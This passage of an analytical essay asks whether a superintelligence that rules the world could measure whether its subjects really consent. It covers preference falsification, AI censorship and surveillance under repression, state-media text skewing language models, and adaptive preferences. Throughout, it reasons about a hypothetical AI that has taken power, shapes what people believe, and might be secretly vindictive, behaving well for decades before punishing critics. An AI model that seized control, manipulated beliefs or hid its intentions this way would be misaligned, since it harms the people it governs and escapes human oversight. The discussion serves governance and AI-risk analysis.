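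Players who switched early gained by choosing the option they preferred but lost by not matching the others. A threshold model correctly predicted for 96% of the groups whether the norm would change. When the players chose the penalty for not matching, they set it too high, and their groups kept norms that had become harmful to them.

This result supports the earlier inference that a superintelligence could not remove all the pressure to conform by promising not to punish critics. No ruler enforced the norm in the experiment, and the players who made the norm hard to abandon were the same ones who suffered as a result. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others. Early dissidents under a real ruler may likewise differ from the silent majority more in temperament than in opinion, so a ruler should not assume that quiet people are content.

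The experimenters gave the players their preferences and therefore knew what each had to gain by switching. Nobody has this information about a real population, so the 96% figure does not mean that anyone could predict revolutions that well. In their VoxEU column about the experiment, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers note that it is hard to know whether a norm reflects what people really think at a given time. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (2022) adds that norm change is often neither gradual nor conscious.

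The game also differs from life under a powerful ruler in where the penalty comes from. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each person meets one other person at random. Choosing green is worth *b* to someone who prefers it, and failing to match the other person costs *c*. If a share *S* of the group has already switched to green, that person does better by switching when

*b* > *c*(1 − 2*S*).

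With *b* at 1 and *c* at 2, the threshold is 25%. Raising *c* to 10 raises the threshold to 45%, but no value of *c* can raise it above 50%, because once half the group has switched, someone who chooses blue fails to match others just as often as someone who chooses green. Social pressure can keep a disliked norm in place for a long time, but once enough people abandon the norm, the pressure starts to work against it.

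Now add a ruler that imposes a penalty *k* on everyone who chooses green, however many others have done so. The condition becomes

*b* > *c*(1 − 2*S*) + *k*.

With *b* at 1, *c* at 2 and *k* at 4, the threshold is 125%, so nobody ever switches. This is the earlier case in which dissent is never worthwhile. A superintelligence that did not need human enforcers could keep *k* that high even if everyone preferred green.

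## AI systems that read opinion under repression

Social media companies in China use AI to scan posts and private messages for political content, and their users know it. In September 2025, a live broadcast caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and long life. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer, vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague.

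AI systems that read opinion under repression decide which messages to delete and which users to watch. They do not judge whether people consent to their government, but they are the closest existing parallel to a superintelligence that infers consent from behavior, because they learn from people who are careful about what they show.

### How self-censorship affects the training data

A censorship model learns to recognize forbidden posts from past examples, but people who fear punishment write few such posts. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. The more a government represses people, the less information their posts contain and the worse its AI performs.

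Suppose people in one country would write 100,000 posts a year criticizing their governor if they felt free to, but fear prevents 99% of those posts. The remaining 1,000 come from unusually bold people, or from careful people using code words, so a model trained on them learns how those people write. A second year of data adds another 1,000 posts of the same kind. If a crisis then prompts everyone else to speak, many of them will use words that are rare in the model's training data.

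According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang tested the argument on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. To approximate how actual censors use machine learning, Yang scored the posts' political sensitivity with a real model from an unnamed Chinese company. An earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, reports that accuracy fell as censorship and repression increased, and fell further during crises. Neither Farrell nor the abstracts give a figure for the drop.

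Adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers about similar subjects improved it significantly, because they contained the kind of language that people on Weibo avoided. Yang and Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that free countries can therefore supply repressive ones with useful training data.

This remedy has limits. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, notes that Weibo users use puns and code words that rarely appear on Twitter and that foreign workers struggle to decode. Law also cites simulations in which outside data did not fully make up for the bias. Human censors still decide the ambiguous cases.

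A superintelligence that governed the whole world would have no freer country to learn from. A reader commenting on Farrell's post recalled an old joke that after communism conquered the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost. The superintelligence could study what people wrote before it took power, but that writing would be about other rulers, and the views in it would become outdated.

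In Kuran's model, some people join an uprising only because staying out has become unsafe. This is a reason to doubt the earlier abstract's description of a crisis as a time when people reveal their true preferences. The result about accuracy doesn't depend on whether these people are sincere, because a censor only has to recognize what they write.

A modern language model is trained on text from much of the internet, which contains many more examples of dissent than Weibo alone, so it would probably recognize a veiled complaint more often than the system Yang tested. But recognizing a complaint does not show how many silent people agree with it. Yang measured how well the system recognized complaints, so applying the result to estimates of public opinion is an inference.

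### Choosing a threshold for suspicion

A system that gives each person a suspicion score needs a cutoff above which the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of cutoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the cutoff is low, the police investigate many innocent people, who come to resent the government, but if it is high, the police miss real opponents.

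Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of the innocent people, it will catch nearly all ten threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. About one in a thousand flagged people will be a threat.

Moving the cutoff exchanges one kind of error for the other. In this invented example, a million people include 100 who are organizing against the government:

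| Cutoff | Organizers caught | Organizers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | About 100,000 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | About 10,000 |
| High | 50 | 50 | About 1,000 |

Even with the high cutoff, about 20 of every 21 people flagged are innocent.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments swing between strict and lenient settings, and give China's pandemic controls as an example. An app assigned each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from traveling to a protest. That November, people across the country demonstrated against the pandemic rules, some holding up blank sheets of paper. On December 7, the government announced that it would greatly relax the rules, but it also detained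 some of the protesters. The example fits the theory only loosely, because the app's main purpose was to control a disease and the government was also under economic pressure to reopen.

Anastasopoulos and Lian believe that better AI cannot solve the problem, partly because real threats are so rare that even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. They claim that no amount of processing power can change this, but it depends on how accurate the system is. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million instead of one in a hundred, scanning a million people would produce about one false alarm instead of about 10,000.

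Their other reasons are that people change their behavior to avoid detection and that local officials manipulate the data they send to their superiors. A superintelligence could avoid the officials' manipulation by collecting its own data. But changes in behavior could limit even a perfect analyst if secret opponents learned to behave exactly like contented citizens.

Belief in a system's abilities can also make people more careful. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff," in which governments exaggerate what their AI can detect, and citizens censor themselves even where nobody is watching. They cite Kuran's theory to explain why the resulting calm can mislead the government. They expect fear to fade once people see the system make mistakes. People might never get that reassurance from a superintelligence, since they would see it make fewer mistakes.

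### Finding dissidents and estimating support

AI can strengthen a government that reads public opinion badly. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in parts of China with more unrest later bought more facial-recognition AI. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, the researchers conclude that the technology entrenches the regime and that the regime's spending stimulates further innovation. Barez, Friend and colleagues likewise argue in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) that citywide face recognition and the rapid removal of posts amplify authoritarian power.

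Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, but that its main strength was profiling users and categorizing information on a large scale. A company could therefore use it to decide whom to watch even if it often deleted the wrong posts.

Another reader of Farrell's post objected that the Chinese government has been in power since 1949 without needing especially good data on what people think. This is a strong argument against the idea that bad data will bring a regime down, but it doesn't show that people consent to the regime.

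The evidence that AI strengthens governments is compatible with Yang's argument. A government can use cameras to identify a wanted organizer whose photograph is on file without learning what anyone else thinks. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for identifying known suspects, but criticize systems that screen everyone. Even a system that found all ten threats in a population of a million would not show whether the other 999,990 people supported the government.

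Conversely, a system can be too inaccurate to identify individual opponents and still give a good estimate of how many there are. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of a ruler's opponents and 10% of its supporters. If 40% of the population opposes the ruler, it flags 42% of people, including many supporters. But a ruler that knows both error rates can calculate the true share:

(42% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 40%.

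If the opponents become more careful and the classifier flags only 45% of them, it will flag 24% of the population. A ruler that still uses the old error rates will then estimate that only 17.5% of people oppose it. Like the concealment rate, the classifier's error rates change as people become more afraid. This calculation uses standard statistics and does not come from Yang's experiment.

### What language models learn from censored text

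A ruler might ask a language model what the public thinks. A model trained on text from a censored country learns from what people were allowed to publish, including official propaganda. The missing criticism and added praise can both affect its answers.

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt looked for signs of censorship in seven American language models. They asked each model to describe more than 1,100 subjects that are sensitive in China (including the names of 500 detained dissidents) and, for comparison, 491 ordinary nouns. They made each request in the Simplified characters used in mainland China and again, with the same wording, in the Traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

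Some of ChatGPT's answers differed sharply between Simplified and Traditional Chinese. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, it described the group's language, music and festivals and mentioned some tension with Han Chinese people. In Traditional characters, it described mass detention and called the government's policy genocidal.

The results were mixed. Four of the seven models gave significantly less opinionated answers about sensitive subjects in Simplified characters than in Traditional. But two of those four also differed significantly on ordinary nouns, which censorship is unlikely to explain. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, from the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. It rated the Simplified answers as more like censored text for four models, but as less like it for both Anthropic models. The researchers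 also counted any significant difference in how often a model refused to answer as possible evidence of bias, even though the models together refused more requests in Traditional characters. The paper's conclusion that every model showed signs of bias is therefore weaker than it sounds.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of official praise. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that overlapped with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, or more than three million. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of this material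 in the training data.

The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an open model, on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China more favorably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news or general web text shifted the answers in the same direction, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

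Companies do not publish enough about their training data for anyone to repeat this experiment on the companies' models, so Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. In a comparison of 37 countries, models also tended to give more favorable answers in the local language where the press was less free. These differences could partly reflect what people in those countries sincerely think, but the Llama experiment shows that scripted news can produce the same effect.

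Most of the commercial models in these two studies are now old. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, reports that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. Completing a phrase is different from agreeing with it, but the result suggests that newer models still absorb this material.

Chinese models must also pass government tests before companies can offer them to the public. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes how researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked four Chinese and five American models 145 politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave inaccurate answers 22% of the time, compared with no more than 10% for the American models. Much of that gap may come from deliberate restrictions rather than censored training data.

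A ruler that asked such a model about public opinion could get back some of its own propaganda. The bias is likely to be larger in languages with little independent writing. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. If one ruler governed everyone, every language would be in this position. Even if that ruler published no propaganda, its subjects' caution would still leave gaps in the text.

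### Predicting votes that nobody cast

Software can also distort public opinion when nobody is afraid. On online consultation platforms such as Polis and Remesh, thousands of people submit proposals and vote on one another's. Nobody has time to read them all, so software predicts how each person would have voted on the proposals they didn't see. Taiwan has used Polis to help shape its rules for Uber and taxis.

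In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) tested several prediction methods on 14 consultations. They hid some of the votes, then checked how many the methods predicted correctly and whether the completed results preserved each proposal's level of support and the differences between groups.

A method can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose it predicts 100 missing votes on each of four proposals and gets 360 right, an accuracy of 90%. If each proposal has as many false yeses as false noes, the mistakes cancel out. But if all 40 mistakes turn a yes into a no on the same proposal, that proposal's predicted approval falls from 80% to 40%. Lequeu and colleagues give an example with the same fall in approval and an accuracy of 75%.

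A model's errors can also hide disagreement between groups. In another of their examples, one group supports the first of two proposals and opposes the second, while another group wants the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups is equally wrong about each group, so it would pass a test that only checked whether it treated the groups equally. But its predictions would make the two groups appear to have the same opinions.

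In the real consultations, a method's accuracy in predicting individual votes explained only about 5% of the variation in how well it preserved approval rates. Even the best method misestimated approval by an average of nearly 22 percentage points in the group it misrepresented most on each proposal. Giving the software more votes from each person made its individual predictions more accurate but hardly improved its estimates of approval rates.

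One of their tests may be too strict. A method counts as distorting support if the completed approval rate falls outside the range suggested by the votes already cast. If the people who voted on a proposal were unusually favorable to it, a method that corrected for this would fail the test. The researchers also used only one language model to predict votes directly, a small one with eight billion parameters, and tested it on three of the consultations. A far more capable system could do much better.

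An AI system that predicts how people would vote attributes to them votes they have not cast. Lequeu and colleagues warn that such predictions can supplement real participation but should not replace it. This matters even more for consent if, as Simmons argues, people have to act in order to consent.

The researchers could at least check their predictions against votes from people who had no evident reason to hide their views. A ruler whose subjects are afraid has no such votes. If it held back some of the answers from its survey showing 97% approval and used a model to predict them, the model could be right 97% of the time by predicting that everyone approves, whatever people privately thought.

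## Sincere support that the ruler has produced

Even if everyone who approved of the superintelligence in its survey meant it, the superintelligence could have produced their approval by shaping what they know, what they compare it with and what they hope for. Researchers produced a small version of this effect in Russia, where they changed people's apparently sincere support for Vladimir Putin by changing how popular he seemed. Philosophers disagree about whether support produced this way can give a ruler authority.

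### Supporting a leader because others do

Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Popularity*, ran an experiment in four Russian surveys between November 2020 and September 2021. About two-thirds of Russians then said they supported Putin, a clear majority but well below the 80% or more who had supported him for almost four years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The researchers could therefore truthfully present the same figure as good or bad news. They told one group that two-thirds of Russians supported the president, a strong and stable majority, and another that only two-thirds did, the lowest level in recent years. A third group received no information. Everyone then said how much they supported the president.

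In the working paper that preceded the article, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) give the results for each survey:

| Survey | Support with no information | Change after good news (points) | Change after bad news (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, November 2020 | 63% | −2 | −8 |
| National, June 2021 | 52% | +1 | −6 |
| Regional, August 2021 | 56% | 0 | −11 |
| The same, by list experiment | 56% | −5 | −12 |
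| National, September 2021 | 67% | −2 | −7 |

Bad news about Putin's popularity lowered support for him by 6 to 11 points when people were asked directly. Good news had no statistically significant effect.

The drop could have come from people who already opposed Putin and now felt safer saying so. To test this, the researchers followed the direct question in the August survey with a list experiment, which conceals each person's answer. If the bad news had only made people more candid, it should have lowered support in the direct answers but not in the list estimate. The list estimate fell by 12 points, so Buckley and colleagues conclude that support for Putin really fell. Lists of politicians may understate support in Russia, as Frye and colleagues found, but this should affect all three groups equally and so not change the difference between them.

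The list result is less precise than the direct one, with a margin of error of about eight points. The sincere drop could therefore have been as small as four points, and the rest could have come from opponents becoming more candid. The researchers also removed about 1,700 of the 16,324 respondents because their counts clashed with their answers to direct questions. Including them raises estimated support from 56% to 72%, but the drop after bad news is almost the same, at 13 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a change in support than of its level.

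Most of the people who stopped supporting the president after bad news had been lukewarm supporters. In the August survey, the share who "mainly" supported him fell from 43% to 34%, while the share who "completely" supported him fell only from 13% to 11%.

The experiment reduced existing support but did not create any. Buckley and colleagues suggest that good news had no effect because people already believed it. But they also report that only about 42% of Russians in December 2021 thought a majority supported the president, so the good news should have surprised many respondents. People may instead pay more attention to bad news. The results are good evidence that some Russians' sincere support depended on Putin seeming popular, and weaker evidence that a ruler can raise support by publishing flattering figures. The researchers asked their questions immediately after giving the news, so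 the effect may have faded afterward.

Such dependence could have a large effect on approval. Suppose that, whatever others think, 50% of people approve of the superintelligence because of its record and 3% disapprove. The other 47% sincerely approve of any ruler if they believe that at least 70% of the population does. Approval will then be 97% if everyone expects 97%, and 50% if everyone expects 50%. A truly secret ballot would confirm either figure. A ruler that honestly published the 97% figure every year would help keep approval at that level.

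Whether such support is reasonable depends on why people follow one another, which the Russian experiment could not determine. Some may treat other people's approval as evidence that a leader is competent. This is sensible if those people have observed the leader themselves, but not if they are all relying on one another. Some may enjoy agreeing with the people around them, which is unrelated to how well the leader governs.

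### How an alternative drops out of discussion

Kuran accepts that hiding preferences can change them by distorting the discussion from which people form their views. Kuran (1993) argues in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* that this can remove an idea altogether. If people treat an idea as unthinkable because voicing it would make them seem immoral, it can eventually become unthought, meaning it no longer occurs to anyone.

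Kuran describes two ways this happens. Within a lifetime, people rely on social proof, judging many things by what others appear to believe. Between generations, people tend not to think about questions that their forebears treated as settled. He calls beliefs soft if they rest only on social proof and hard if they come from a person's own observation and reasoning. A subject of the superintelligence can form a hard belief about hospital queues by standing in one. After 60 years without elections, however, their belief that humans could not govern themselves as well as it does would probably be soft.

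A survey under the superintelligence could therefore show the same approval rate for decades while the level of sincere support changed. Suppose that when the ruler takes power, 40% of people would rather have an elected government, but only 3% dare to say so. The other 37% never defend elections in front of their children. Two generations later, only 3% of people want elections, and they all say so. The survey shows 97% approval both times. A ruler that corrected perfectly for concealment would find that its true support had risen from 60% to 97%, although nobody had ever won an argument in favor of its rule.

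The political scientist James Scott thought that people under domination rarely lose the idea of an alternative. *Power* (Lukes, 2021) discusses his studies of slaves, serfs and untouchables, who deferred to their masters in public but mocked them in slave quarters, taverns and folktales. According to Scott, they could easily imagine being free or having their masters serve them. They revolted fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

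Scott allowed that people may come to accept their subordination if they have a chance of rising out of it, or if they have nowhere to talk freely, as in some prisons and political re-education camps. A superintelligence might create both conditions by offering its subjects good careers and monitoring every conversation. Lukes also objects that Scott assumes the answer, because he treats quiet people as pretending unless there is evidence that they are not. Scott's examples come mostly from openly brutal systems, where sincere acceptance may be least likely. The same person can also pretend about some things and believe others.

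### Wants that fit the circumstances

The philosopher Jon Elster's standard example of an adaptive preference is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Such adjustments are not always a problem, since a person who learns that they will never be a concert pianist may be wise to take up gardening. As Lukes explains, Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do, and with people who change their minds through experience. These people have some control over how their desires form, whereas the fox's desire changes without its noticing, only because the grapes are out of reach.

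The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey taken in India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although women were more deprived of food and health care. Sen argues that the widows had quietly accepted their deprivation. Some may instead have noticed that they were unwell but thought it improper to complain, which would make this partly a case of preference falsification. The survey cannot distinguish the two explanations. A doctor could have found that the widows' answers were wrong, but no medical examination would show whether a population is wrong to be content with its ruler.

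Lukes regards shaping people's desires as perhaps the supreme form of power, since a ruler that can do it faces no resistance and needs no threats. Elster doubted that rulers could do it deliberately. He thought resignation, like some other states of mind, arises only as a by-product, and that trying to produce it is self-defeating. Lukes sees no reason to believe this, and cites John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian men used education to make women want to submit. Mill wrote that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one." A superintelligence in the position of Kumar's babysitter could do this even more easily than Mill's Victorian men. Like Kumar, Lukes thinks power can also shape desires without anyone intending it.

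Philosophers also need a way to tell which adapted preferences to distrust. Martha Nussbaum describes an Indian woman who carried heavy loads at a brick kiln. Employers there never promoted women or let them learn the skills available to men, and she considered this natural. Nussbaum attributes such attitudes to lifelong socialization and a lack of information. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) proposes a narrower test, under which a preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if they formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if they would probably give it up in better ones.

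The brick worker's acceptance of her job seems to meet Khader's conditions, but contentment under the superintelligence may not. Its subjects are healthy, well paid and safe, so their contentment conflicts with their flourishing only if flourishing includes having a say in how they are governed. People who agree on every fact about what the subjects want and how they came to want it could still disagree about whether flourishing includes this, and so about whether the contentment is adaptive or a reasonable response to good government.

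### Acceptance that power has produced

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test that does not require a theory of flourishing. His *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) argues that a state owes a justification to everyone over whom it claims authority. A state that merely overpowers people, as an invading army does, claims no authority over them. If it also tells them that they would be wrong to resist, it has to explain why, and it cannot give its power as the reason.

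Williams adds what he calls the critical theory principle. If people accept a justification for coercive power, their acceptance does not count if that same power produced it. He thinks this is obvious when rulers drill people into obedience, and that the difficulty is deciding what "produced" means in subtler cases.

In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2021) draws on Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) to explain what is wrong with such acceptance. Pupils who believe that their society is just because their teachers say so, and who trust their teachers because a just society appointed them, are reasoning in a circle. If they discover that they accept the claim only because of somebody's power, they no longer have any reason to accept it.

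A ruler that people like because it governs well is a hard case for the principle. For example, patients may approve of the superintelligence because hospital queues are short, and the queues are short because it funds hospitals with taxes that people cannot refuse to pay. Without its coercive power there would be neither short queues nor approval, so in a causal sense its power produced the approval. If this were enough to disqualify support, no government could earn support by governing well.

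The words "sole reason" avoid this result. A patient who approves because she saw a doctor within an hour doesn't have to trust the ruler to know that she did. If she learns that the ruler's power shortened the queue, she has no reason to withdraw her approval, because she approves of that use of power. A pupil who learns that a teacher was ordered to praise the ruler does have a reason to withdraw approval, since the praise was the pupil's only evidence.

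Aytac finds another gap in the principle, in a case where a ruler discriminates against a minority. The discrimination strengthens the majority's sense of belonging together with the ruler, and the majority accepts the ruler's authority out of group loyalty. The ruler's power produced this acceptance, but the ruler did not coerce the majority. Aytac therefore proposes discounting acceptance produced by the ruler's power only if the ruler also exercises the relevant power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept its authority. This change may be right for identifying who is dominated, but the majority's loyalty would still be poor evidence that the ruler deserved its authority.

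Even the patient's approval may be less independent than it looks. She can check how long she waited, but she also needs a standard for judging a government. If the ruler's schools taught her that governments exist to provide services and that being able to remove them is unimportant, then the ruler has produced part of the reason that is supposed to justify its power.

People can also have more than one sufficient reason to approve of a ruler. Suppose the hospitals and her schooling would each be enough on their own to make the patient approve. Her approval passes the test because power is not the sole reason for it. It would also have survived a collapse in the quality of government, because her schooling alone would have sustained it.

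### Whether it is paternalistic to discount sincere support

All preferences have causes. People in democracies learn to value elections from parents, teachers and television, and many of those teachers work for the state. If being influenced disqualified a preference, hardly any would be left. Some followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault drew roughly this conclusion, arguing that power forms everyone's identity and judgment. Lukes replies that if this were true, nobody could explain why people resist domination or on what basis anyone criticizes it. He also notes that Foucault later gave up the extreme version.

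A second complaint is that it insults contented people to tell them their contentment doesn't count. The political scientist Colin Hay accused Lukes of treating ordinary people as dupes whose true interests only an academic can see. The complaint has some force, because Communist parties often claimed to know what workers really wanted when the workers said otherwise. Lukes answers that one can recognize a power to mislead people without claiming special access to the truth, and that doing so gives no one the right to rule them. Mill described how men shaped women's wishes, but he acknowledged that more and more women saw this for themselves.

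The complaint is strongest when someone wants to override a person's choice. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery because everyone around them has always taught them that only productive lives are valuable. The preference is genuine, yet the consent may not be fully effective, and a surgeon who operates may be acting wrongly. But refusing would deny the patient something they sincerely want.

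Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts from the tension that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious. He distinguishes two kinds of autonomy, sovereignty (having the final say over one's own affairs) and nonalienation (living by one's own values). He also proposes a criterion for when choices that come from adaptive preferences are less than fully autonomous. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, points out that on Enoch's account such choices lose some of their usual protection against interference by others.

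A superintelligence could exploit this by arguing that people who object to its rule learned their love of elections from earlier governments, so it need not take their objections seriously. Williams's principle would not support that argument, because it gives a reason to discount people's acceptance of a ruler's justification, not their refusal of it. If the ruler discounts the objections of the 3%, those people lose their say, whereas if outsiders discount the approval of the other 97%, the ruler loses a claim to authority and its subjects lose nothing, since they can still approve of it, use the hospitals and obey the law.

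This only partly answers the charge of paternalism. If the 97% sincerely want the superintelligence to rule, outsiders who consider its mandate invalid and remove it would be forcing a change on people who had not asked for one. Rejecting a ruler's claim to a mandate is compatible with respecting its subjects, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to decide who should govern them.

### Persuasion and manufactured assent

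Lukes suggests that people's real interests show in what they choose when they are relatively free of the other party's power, for example through democratic participation. Nussbaum describes an example from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where women joined development groups in which they could talk with one another. Traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them soon no longer did.

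The sociologist Ted Benton raised several objections to this test. Nobody can say how much of a ruler's power has to be withdrawn before people's choices count as their own. Someone else, such as the organizers of a women's group, may be influencing them in the meantime. And if people had grown up in a completely different society, they might be so different that we could learn little about them here from their choices there. Lukes accepts that the women's groups are good evidence only if nobody can find such an outside influence. He also gives up the idea that there is one correct list of a person's real interests.

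A more modest test is whether approval would have been lower if the ruler had governed badly. This test is an inference from the circularity that Aytac describes, and it doesn't require knowing what people would want in a world without power. Suppose an observer thinks a ruler is equally likely to be governing well or badly. If people can find out which, perhaps nine in ten good rulers and one in ten bad ones will win overwhelming approval. Seeing such approval then raises the probability that the ruler is good from 50% to 90%. But if rulers control schools and news so well that nine in ten bad ones win such approval too, the probability stays at 50%.

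Persuasion by good results passes this test because people can still discover bad results. A government can also teach children to admire it and pass, as long as they hear from its critics, can compare it with other governments and can see its failures for themselves. This makes influence a matter of degree, which fits ordinary judgments about democracies better than a rule against all influence.

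A ruler can fail the test even if it governs very well. If the superintelligence controls everything its subjects learn, the patient with the short wait may have good reason to approve of it, but an observer who sees only her approval cannot tell her from someone who would have praised any ruler. Williams thought that liberals value free speech first of all because citizens and others need to know whether a state is meeting its duty to justify itself. A ruler that suppressed criticism because it was sure it governed well would prevent anyone else from finding out whether it did.

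## Whether a superintelligence could correct for its own presence

A superintelligence that knew all this could question its 97% approval. It could estimate how many people were hiding their opposition, or look for evidence in what they said and felt in private. It could promise never to punish dissent, or consult opinions people recorded before it came to power. It could also give people a secret ballot or a way to leave that it could not interfere with.

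### Subtracting the concealment

To correct its survey, the ruler needs to know the concealment rate, *q*, which it might measure by experiment. For example, it could randomly assign districts a fine of 300, 200 or 100 credits for criticizing it. If 1%, 2% and 4% of people then criticize it openly, open criticism doubles with each cut of 100 credits. The ruler could predict that 8% would criticize it if there were no fine.

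No dictator has had evidence this good, but the prediction assumes that the pattern continues down to a fine of zero. In Kuran's model, a tiny change can raise open opposition from 10% to 90%, so removing the last 100 credits might have a much larger effect than removing the first. The ruler could check by abolishing the fine in a few districts, but people there would still know that the ruler could bring it back, runs the hospitals and employs their relatives. The fear this causes is present in every district, so comparing districts can't measure it.

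The ruler could instead estimate *q* from people who lived under human dictators and later spoke freely, but it would have to assume that people hide their views from a superintelligence as they hid them from the secret police. That assumption is doubtful because Goergen and colleagues found that people present themselves differently to an AI than to a human assessor.

Publishing the correction could also make it wrong. If the ruler announced that it interpreted 97% approval as 60% support, its opponents would learn that many others opposed it too, and some would start to speak out. Others might become more careful because they thought the ruler could detect their lies. Either reaction would change *q*, and the ruler would have to measure it again.

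### Reading private evidence

A ruler that read people's messages would probably find complaints that its survey had missed, but only until people learned that it was reading them. If a sender expects the ruler to read a message, the message shows a public preference, even if it is addressed to one friend, so the ruler would need a separate concealment rate for messages.

The ruler could read people's messages in secret, but then it could not show anyone the evidence for its mandate. Once it explained how it knew what people thought, they would start to watch what they wrote. Also, people who did not know anyone was asking for their consent could not have meant their messages as an answer.

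Some evidence might be impossible to fake. If a brain scanner could detect without error whether people are glad that the superintelligence rules, nobody could hide their opposition from it, and a finding that 97% were glad would be correct. But like the survey, the scanner would measure approval, not consent. People who are scanned automatically can't even abstain or ask for time to think.

People may also have no settled opinion for the scanner to find. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they decide, and that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to express it. A woman might feel grateful to the ruler as she leaves the hospital and resent it an hour later, when she learns that it is closing her son's school. Neither feeling is her verdict on whether it should govern. She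 may not reach one until someone asks her, and it might depend on whom she talks to first.

Revel and Pénigaud add that voters decide for themselves how to turn their preferences into a vote, and that everyone can see that each vote counts equally. With a scanner, the ruler would decide which brain states counted as support and how much weight to give them.

### Promising not to punish

The superintelligence doesn't need public support to stay in power, so its promise to leave critics alone could well be sincere. People might come to believe the promise by watching what happens to critics. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 20% chance that the ruler is secretly vindictive, and that a vindictive ruler would have a 10% chance of punishing critics each year. If 20 years pass without a punishment, she should lower her estimate from 20% to 3%.

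This reasoning fails if a vindictive ruler would be patient. A ruler that planned to punish its critics only after winning everyone's trust would also behave perfectly for 20 years, so her estimate should stay at 20%. Such patience is more plausible in a superintelligence than in a human dictator, who will grow old and may lose power before getting the chance. A clean record is also weak evidence if the ruler has had few critics to punish.

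Even a small remaining doubt can keep people quiet. Suppose speaking out is worth 1 to this citizen, and she would lose 100 if the ruler turned out to be vindictive. She will speak only if she thinks the chance of this is below 1%. At 3% she stays silent, although she is 97% confident that the ruler is harmless.

Human governments can make such promises more credible by giving someone else, such as a court or an electorate, the power to enforce them. Sparrow bases his argument on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it does. To avoid dominating its citizens, a government must be "hostage to reason." It has to justify what it does, and citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could explain its decisions,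 but its subjects could not overthrow it.

Sparrow also considers a superintelligence designed so that it cannot want to act against people's interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and warns that making a machine's motives permanent would also preserve any mistake in its idea of those interests. For the survey to be reliable, people would also have to know that the limit existed and worked. Most of them could not examine the machine and would have to trust experts or the ruler's assurances.

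People who depend on a powerful ruler have a reason to hide their views, but they don't always do so. Small children rely on their parents for everything and still tell them when they dislike dinner. A generation that grew up with a gentle superintelligence might speak to it just as freely. If so, the superintelligence's survey of their views could be accurate, though Sparrow's objection to its power would still stand.

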